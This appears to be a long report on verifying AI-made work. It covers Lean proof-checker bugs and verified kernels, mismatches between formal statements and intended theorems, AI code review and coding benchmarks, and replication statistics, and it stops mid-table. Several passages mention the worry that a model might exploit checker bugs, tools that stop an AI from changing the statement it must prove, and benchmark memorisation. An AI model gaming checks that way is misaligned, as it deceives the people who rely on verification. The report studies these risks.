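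Paulson's criticism of the size of Lean's kernel is stronger. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants start from a few basic rules and derive complicated types from them, which takes more work but keeps those types out of the kernel. Lean builds them into its kernel, where a programming mistake can make a false theorem pass. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs too. Lean's developers seem to accept part of his criticism, since they are now working on simpler kernels.

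Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut up strings of text, which made the program display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. A tick on one person's screen is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct, and exporting the proof to separate checkers is a sensible precaution.

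According to Breitner, these bugs became more urgent in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them, and because people worried that a model asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not yet seen a model try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history.

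### A checker with its own proof

Comparing several checkers makes an undetected mistake less likely but can't rule one out. Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. Claude wrote that checker, con-leche, and its proof in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura announced it in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), five weeks before Alpöge's release.

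The correctness proof works by translating Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. False becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the translation would turn that proof into a member of a set that has no members, which is impossible. The correctness proof shows that the translation works for everything con-leche accepts, so it rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof" and contradictions in the part of Lean's logic that con-leche implements.

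The extra safety does not slow checking down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, while a person reading at Cutts's rate would need about 520 eight-hour days to read Mathlib's 2.5 million lines.

The proof assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Hales, writing for readers who are used to set theory and uneasy about Lean's type theory, finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Werner. It showed how to translate set theory into type theory, and a version of type theory back into set theory with some added axioms. These axioms assert that there are inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) made the connection more exact. It showed that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if set theory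 with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in this form, so anyone who accepts that version of set theory has no reason to distrust Lean's logic on it, though they may still doubt Lean's software.

Con-leche's proof also doesn't cover the compiler, which turns the checker into instructions for a computer, or the other software the checker needs to run. To guard against errors there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. For a false proof to get through, a compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in a similar way.

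Confidence in con-leche's correctness also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. Bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. This looks like an infinite regress, in which every checker needs another checker to verify it.

The regress is less serious because one mistake in the chain isn't enough to let a false theorem through. Even if the official kernel still has a bug, con-leche's correctness proof is unsound only if it depends on that bug, and con-leche accepts false theorems only if it also contains a mistake of its own. The Riemann proof would have to exploit that mistake and also get past the official kernel and the checkers that third parties wrote in other languages. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million.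 The true figure is probably higher, because checkers can share mistakes and someone may design a proof to exploit them. The Collatz case shows that both can happen, but also that such a proof may not survive for long once people start examining it closely.

No checker for a logic as strong as Lean's can come with a guarantee that assumes nothing. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, if strong enough for arithmetic, can prove its own consistency. Refereeing also rests on assumptions, since referees take the axioms for granted, along with many theorems they have never checked. The reasonable test is whether the part that must be trusted is small and open to inspection. For the Riemann proof, that part consists of a short statement with its definitions, a few checkers, the machines they run on and a well-studied set theory.

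### What it costs to check a huge proof

Checking a very long proof also takes powerful computers. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), but it relied on a large body of earlier work that the Lean version also had to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. People wrote one line of the code, which states the theorem. Claude agents wrote nearly all the rest, adapting 106 files from earlier human projects. The agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, which exposed several false ones early.

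Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some intermediate results differ from those in the papers they follow. These differences do not threaten the final theorem, because Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof of it, whether or not that proof follows the published one.

Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise part of the same theorem, and Anthropic asked Buzzard for an opinion on its code. Xena recounts that Buzzard quickly ran out of memory trying to compile the code, and declined to vouch for the proof without being able to compile it. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof passed on that machine. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It has only about five times as many lines, so each line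 took almost four times as long on average.

The company that produced the proof also had to supply the computer for checking it, which is awkward. If only a few firms can afford such machines, everyone else will have to trust those firms or whoever they invite to run the check. Many people can reduce this problem by comparing results from different machines, as they did with the even longer Riemann proof, but an obscure theorem may not attract dozens of volunteers.

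Buzzard thinks the Fermat proof taught mathematicians almost nothing new about the theorem, since nearly all of them already believed it. He expects more from formalising new research. Some papers in number theory depend on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has fully written down. A proof in Lean can't leave such a gap, so formalising these papers will show exactly which results they rely on.

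De Moura warned in October that the current way of using external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. The Riemann proof, at about 17 million lines, went through several external checkers within a day, but one project already had more than 50 million lines, and members of the Lean community were proposing libraries of over a billion. Lean's developers want more compact files, and checkers that can recheck only the parts of a library that have changed. Better software and larger machines will probably allow larger projects to be checked.

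## Whether the theorem checked is the theorem meant

A proof checker's kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, which is the theorem as written in code. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, and a faster checker doesn't help with that.

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. This code, adapted from Buzzard's, looks like the same claim:

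```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

∀ means "for all", and ℕ means the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as properly written. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than zero would correct it.

Nobody can prove a false statement, so anyone trying to prove this one would probably notice the mistake. But an AI system looking for a counterexample would find one at once, and Lean would accept it as a refutation of "Fermat". A misstatement can also be true but trivial. If the statement required x, y and z to be less than zero, no natural numbers would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

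Lean's conventions can hide mistakes too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. But Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes n to be 0 and accepts proofs about it.

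Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a definition of this general kind picks out a number. They conclude that perfectly faithful translation into code is harder than any computational problem. Their conclusion holds in the worst cases but is weak evidence about ordinary papers. Mathematicians usually show that a number exists before they use it, and a translator who is unsure can add its existence to the theorem as an assumption.

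### Definitions that nobody has checked

How much people have to read depends on the subject. Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but not of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about which features of certain geometric shapes come from smaller shapes inside them. When Buzzard wrote in November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacked some of the concepts involved.

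The classification of finite simple groups shows the difficulty on a larger scale. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

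About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. They announced it as complete in 1983, but filling a gap in it took another 1,221 pages in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). By 2015 the few people who knew the whole proof well were growing old. Scientific American reported that four of them had written a 350-page overview. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described a project by Ronald Solomon and others, then only partly done, to rewrite the proof.

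In October 2026 Axiom announced that its AI agents had formalised the proof in 24 days, using 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof. The most serious concerned a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a false claim that formalisation exposed 40 years later. Solomon and Richard Lyons, who co-wrote the overview and knew the original proof, helped to repair the argument with a new theorem based on work Solomon had done in 1976.

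The kernel has checked all 43.1 million lines, but somebody also needs to read the definitions. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of them, including the definitions of the sporadic groups. At the reading speed that Cutts assumed for the Riemann proof, reading the definitions would take about nine hours, while reading all 43.1 million lines would take more than 30 years of working days. The reader also has to know what the sporadic groups are supposed to be. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. They are in Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write and review the code while people control the plans.

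Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code defined the Monster wrongly, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not have a proof. But a proof can't rule out a list that includes too much. If one family were defined so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would be true, easy to prove and worthless. The length of Axiom's proof suggests that no definition is that loose, though a smaller error of this kind could go unnoticed.

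### Code that proves something else

Even if every definition is right, the code may prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. By Buzzard's count, 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in about 38 (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

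OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the paper's main claim.

People make this mistake about their own work as well. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one website's claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. More kernels would not have caught these errors, because kernels check the Lean files, not the website's text.

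### A correct theorem with an unchecked written proof

A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is supposed to translate, as the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the AI system may have fixed a mistake in the written proof or found another argument, so the written proof may still be wrong.

They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in that range. They asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean's acceptance of that proof is good evidence for the theorem but not for the argument they had supplied.

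The main example Bastounis and colleagues give is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by using those of a related function up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. In a later step, about the pressure in the fluid, the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other.

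The closest thing to a reply is *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven experts on formalisation. They had little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution was correct, although they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also agreed that many papers in OpenAI's October release differ from their code "in subtle or significant ways".

A defender of OpenAI could add that a Lean proof needs no support from the paper, which is a good answer if the question is whether the theorem is true. Lemma 8.6 is also a fairly mild example, because the code proves the theorem using the weaker bound, so a mistake in the stronger one would probably be easy to repair. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere can't cite the code as proof of it, and someone learning the method from the paper can't rely on the code to confirm it either.

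The Navier–Stokes case also shows that people can disagree about which theorem they meant before anyone writes code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved statements C and D of the official prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem, and that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper on it in November. Translating the official wording perfectly into code would not have settled this disagreement.

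### Ways to check a formal statement

The safest remedy is to state theorems using a library whose definitions experts have already vetted, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But vetting takes skilled people a long time, and a developer quoted in Scientific American said that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas of mathematics.

It is tempting to build on definitions before anyone has vetted them. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) connected Axiom's classification to another library to formalise a famous conjecture about the Monster. Guu reports that projects reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked, and that later updates can change what a definition means while the code still compiles. Guu calls the result "semantic debt" and concludes that users have to trust the maintainers and experts who review these libraries. Mathematicians therefore still depend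 on other people for the definitions, even if they no longer do for the proofs.

AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but an early attempt went badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined the book and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. The systems that checked the translations may have been prone to the same errors as those that produced them.

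Comparison tools, which also helped to certify the Riemann proof, solve a narrower problem. One called Comparator, used in FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), stops an AI system from changing the statement it has to prove. But if that statement were the trivial version of Fermat's Last Theorem, with x, y and z less than zero, Comparator would still report a match. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* helps people compare each paper's statements with the Lean versions by showing them side by side and linking to the definitions. A notice on the site warns that people still need to verify that the two agree.

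Two groups can also write the same statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one group allowed zero in Fermat's Last Theorem and the other did not, they could not prove this. The classification already has a second statement, which van Doorn (2019) presented in Lean in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, seven years before Axiom's proof. A proof that the two are equivalent would be good evidence for both, because different people and systems produced them in different ways. Agreement between two AI systems that had learned from the same texts would be weaker evidence, since they might misread a definition in the same way.

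People can also test a definition by proving facts that ought to follow from it. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, so if Lean can prove that the group in the code has any other number, the definition is wrong. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Checking sizes can catch some errors that Axiom's proof can't, because a family defined too loosely may contain groups of the wrong size. But different simple groups can have the same size, so Höhn also counted certain types of element to distinguish two families whose sizes match. Höhn's groups are separate from those in Tau Ceti, so somebody would need to prove that the two sets match before using one to check the other.

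In 2024 a member of the Lean community predicted that the sporadic groups would be easy to define but that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. AI systems have since made such proofs much easier to produce, and a kernel can check them. Testing definitions by proving facts about them may therefore become routine, though people still have to know which facts to expect.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem is easiest for someone who formalises their own work. Mitchell Taylor, who uses AI and Lean to verify research papers and explains the method in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), already knows what each theorem is meant to state. When an AI system has produced the theorem, readers have to learn enough of the subject to judge the statement. If the statement uses only familiar terms, as Fermat's Last Theorem does, formal proof removes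 most of the burden of knowledge.

A student still needs years of training just to understand a problem like the Hodge conjecture, and Lean does not shorten that training. But once experts have vetted a definition, mathematicians can use it in any number of theorems, as long as later updates preserve its meaning. The work of checking statements should therefore grow with the number of new concepts, which has so far been much smaller than the number of new results. That advantage would shrink if AI systems began to introduce concepts as quickly as they now prove theorems.

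## Checking AI-made designs and software

Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a design has to work in a world that no specification, meaning a statement of what the design must do, can describe fully. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and swayed sideways under its first crowds. Dallard and colleagues (2001), who worked on the project, explained in *The London Millennium Footbridge* that people adjusted their steps to small movements of the deck, which made the movements larger. The design had met the standards of the time, which did not cover this effect. The owners closed the bridge after two days and reopened it in 2002.

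### Testing, inspection, certification and proof

Engineers have four main ways to check a design. The table applies them to an insulin pump, a device that automatically gives insulin to people with diabetes.

| Method | What the checker does | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the pump and compares its doses with the correct ones | Faults in any situation that the tests leave out |
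| Inspection | Reads the code and drawings, looking for mistakes | Faults that need more time or other expertise to see |
| Certification | Confirms for an authority that the pump meets a published standard | Dangers that the standard leaves out, and gaps in the maker's records |
| Proof against a specification | Proves that the code meets the specification for every input | Mistakes in the specification, and faults outside the code, such as a broken sensor |

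Tests leave out most situations because there are too many to try. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A proof can show that the program meets its specification for all of them, but the specification may be wrong. If someone confused two strengths of insulin when writing the specification for an insulin pump, the pump would give the wrong dose even though the proof was valid.

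### AI-written code and the people who review it

Researchers have more data on AI in software than in any other kind of design. To change a shared program, a programmer submits the proposed change as a pull request. Reviewers inspect it, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the program, decides whether to merge it.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it, rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity rose by 41%, and the extra warnings and complexity seem to have slowed the projects down later. However,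 a warning is not necessarily a defect, and the adopters all started using Cursor by March 2025, when AI models were much weaker.

The evidence on reviewers' workload is mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. The increase per change is modest, but AI also produces many more changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many AI-written pull requests received no review and that AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest.

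Some AI-written changes take far more effort to review than others. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests instantly. Many of these were probably simple, but maintainers may also have merged some without looking closely. In other cases, a reviewer wrote comments that called for judgement and the agent never responded, which wasted the reviewer's time. A model that used only simple features, such as a change's size and file types, flagged a fifth of the pull requests in advance and caught 69% of the ones that took the most effort. Maintainers could use such a model to decide what to read first, but it doesn't assess whether the code is correct.

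The most recent data come from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, for which Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards broader questions such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. This is partly because AI tools now catch many small faults. But developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume. AI review may still save time, since the most overloaded developers may be the most likely to try it. Developers found it more helpful when their employer supported reviewing properly and when code authors checked more before submitting a change.

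Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini and colleagues describe using one AI system to check another as a "tempting shortcut", because the two systems' errors may be correlated.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

AI companies long measured coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real problems in Python projects. A model received a description of a problem and the program's code, and wrote a fix. Hidden tests then checked whether the fix worked.

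METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which fixes were written by AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time therefore scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

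METR warns against treating this as a limit on what AI can do. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 68% figure is also relevant to inspection, since the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had once approved.

The tests could also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. The audit found flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

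That makes about 82 flawed tasks, so a model that failed them all could score at most 84% on the full set of 500. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which the model must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a detail from the program's release notes. High scores had therefore come to depend partly on memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026.

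FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is an attempt to measure what maintainers want. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the grading criteria themselves. Some criteria are "blockers", and failing one is serious enough to stop a merge. Ordinary tests check what the program does. The graders also run the AI system's own tests on the original, faulty program. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. An AI model judges style against the maintainers' criteria.

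In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so no test of the program's behaviour would have caught this. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to the new place and the others to the old one. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

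Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the marks. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best published score so far. That score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge, since a model that cleared every blocker on 60% of tasks and earned 82% of the marks on those would score about the same.

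FrontierCode is a better test than SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders can check less of it. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also stops other people from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Maintainers can also miss faults in the code they approve. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because closer review had exposed subtle faults. An AI agent found a security hole in one project's merged code.

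### Proving that software meets its specification

For some software, people have replaced most testing with proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Testing had found 16 defects, and the proof work uncovered 144 more.

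The proof runs to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day for each line of code it verified. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Few companies would pay for that, which is why verified software has mostly remained small.

AI systems are reducing the effort this takes. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write programs from thousands of formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and on 27% in Lean. The programs were small, and the models are now old. A more recent example is con-leche, the verified proof checker that Claude wrote.

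When proofs are easy to produce, people still have to check the specifications. The main specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code it described. A sorting program has a short specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. If the specification left out "the same items", a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. For a web browser or a medical record system, people would first have to agree on what the program should do, and a complete specification might be as hard to read as the code.

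The proof of seL4 also assumed that the hardware worked as described. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory. seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected processors, even though the proof contained no mistake.

### Guarantees for AI systems that act in the world

Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that control machines or carry out plans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. People could then rely on a powerful system without understanding how it chooses its actions,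 much as they can rely on a Lean proof they can't follow.

The difficulty is that a proof of safety depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre a second and must stop before it touches anyone. The stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is the speed and a is how strongly the brakes slow the arm. If a is 5 metres per second squared, the arm stops within 10 centimetres, and a verifier can prove that a gap of 15 centimetres is safe. If worn brakes cut a to 2.5, the arm needs 20 centimetres and hits the person. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is no longer true.

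Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can prove the symbols match the world. Dickson doubts that people will ever have models and measurements detailed enough to guarantee how an AI system will affect something as complicated as a human body or a society.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the model need not be exact if it leaves a safety margin. If it allows for any value of a down to 2, the verifier will require a gap of 25 centimetres, and the arm will stop in time even with the worn brakes. A sensor can also switch the arm off when braking gets weaker than the model allows. This is a good answer for a robot arm, because engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them. It doesn't work well for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company, since nobody could list everything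 that might go wrong, let alone set a safe margin for each. Proof therefore looks most useful for the parts of a system that engineers already understand well, such as its brakes, access controls and software.

### Wireless chips that nobody fully understands

Physical designs can work even when their makers can't explain them. Engineers at Princeton and their colleagues reported such a case in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan and colleagues, 2024), in which they used AI to design metal patterns that guide and combine signals in high-frequency wireless chips. A human designer usually starts from a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjusts its dimensions. The AI method divides the area into small squares and either fills each with metal or leaves it empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰.

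The engineers trained a neural network on simulated patterns until it could predict how a new pattern would carry signals at each frequency. A search program then proposed patterns and kept those whose predicted behaviour best matched what the engineers had asked for. This took minutes, and the resulting designs looked random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, told Princeton's engineering school that people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He also said that the method has pitfalls that human designers still need to correct.

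The team had chips made and measured their performance across a range of frequencies. The measurements are good evidence that the chips work under laboratory conditions, and people can accept them without understanding the pattern. But they don't show how the chips will perform after ten years of use, in extreme heat or beside other circuits. The designer of a conventional circuit knows what each part is for, and so has some idea which changes will matter. With an apparently random pattern, engineers have to simulate or measure the effect of each change.

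People can reliably check an AI-made chip design because the physics is well understood. The equations that govern electric and magnetic fields apply to a strange pattern as much as to a coil, so a detailed simulation can test the neural network's prediction before anyone makes the chip. But people lack a simple explanation of why the pattern works better than others.

An older experiment shows what can happen when a design depends on something its maker hasn't modelled. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit for telling two tones apart. The program tried thousands of variations on a real chip and kept the best. The final circuit worked perfectly, but some of the cells it needed had no visible connection to the rest. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip,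 it worked less well. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the silicon in its original position, and testing it only there would not have revealed this.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude had designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Before a manufacturer sold such a device, engineers would normally test many copies from different production batches, over the full range of temperatures and voltages that might occur in use. AI can shorten the design work to minutes, but testing how a device ages still takes weeks or months, even when engineers use heat to speed up the wear.

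## Replication of experimental and statistical findings

Researchers can test a finding by repeating the analysis or the whole study. Suppose a study of 300 children reports that those who sleep an hour longer score five points higher in a maths test. A sceptic could rerun the study's program on its data to see whether the result is again five points. The sceptic could also reanalyse the data in another reasonable way, perhaps by allowing for the parents' income, or repeat the study with other children.

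A rerun catches copying mistakes and missing files, but if the program counts some children twice, it will count them twice again. A reanalysis with new code might expose that mistake, and it shows whether the five points depend on one analyst's choices. As with drug trials, only repeating the study with new participants can help rule out luck. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) calls a finding reproducible if it survives a rerun, robust if it survives reanalysis and replicable if it survives a repeat on new data.

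### Repeating a study without the expertise behind it

People who repeat a study take its hypothesis and method from the paper, so they don't need the expertise that produced the idea. They can also write down beforehand what result would count as success, which leaves less to their judgement afterwards. As the aspirin example showed, they can test a drug without understanding it, and a trial would work just as well if an AI system had proposed the drug for reasons nobody could follow.

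Replicating a finding from a paper fails when the method depends on skill that a paper can't convey. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser.

In 1969, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Most physicists who tried to repeat the result found nothing, but they could not tell whether Weber was wrong or their detectors were worse than his. To know whether a detector was good, they needed to know whether there were waves for it to find, which was the question they had built it to answer. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the "experimenter's regress". Physicists partly escaped it by feeding artificial signals of known strength into their detectors, much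 as a biologist testing a new drug includes one that is known to work.

Even when a study needs no special equipment, people can disagree about what counts as a replication. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to prompt people's reactions. A new study could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered, and working that out takes some understanding of the original claim.

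### How a wider search produces more false findings

AI systems can test far more hypotheses than people can, which may lower the share that are true. John Ioannidis made the arithmetic of this problem famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Suppose researchers test 10,000 hypotheses with studies that detect 80% of true effects (80% power) and wrongly report an effect in 5% of cases where none exists (a 5% false-positive rate).

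| | 10% of hypotheses true | 1% of hypotheses true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positive findings | 800 | 80 |
| False positive findings | 450 | 495 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 64% | 14% |
| Share true after one successful replication | 97% | 72% |

In the right-hand column, repeating all 575 positive findings would confirm 80% of the 80 true ones, or 64, and 5% of the 495 false ones, or about 25. Of those 89 confirmed findings, 72% would be true. Researchers would carry out about nine repeats for each true finding they confirmed, compared with two in the left-hand column.

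The 72% figure holds only if the two studies make their mistakes independently, so that a false hypothesis that passed the original study still has only a 5% chance of passing the repeat. Suppose instead that half the false positives came from a faulty measuring method that the repeat also uses. All of those would pass again, and a successful replication would raise the share of true findings from 14% to only about 20%. The same problem arises if an AI system that checks a finding tends to miss the same errors as the system that produced it.

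The fall from 10% to 1% is also an assumption. AI systems might choose hypotheses better than people do, and researchers can raise the standard of evidence when they search more widely, as geneticists do when they scan the whole genome. If larger samples let researchers cut the false-positive rate to 0.5% without losing power, 62% of positive findings would be true even if only 1% of the hypotheses tested were.

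### Half of the findings replicated

The largest replication project so far is SCORE, short for Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence. It involved 865 researchers, began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. The project drew on 3,900 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science reports these results:

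| Test | Papers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun or reconstruct the same analysis | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
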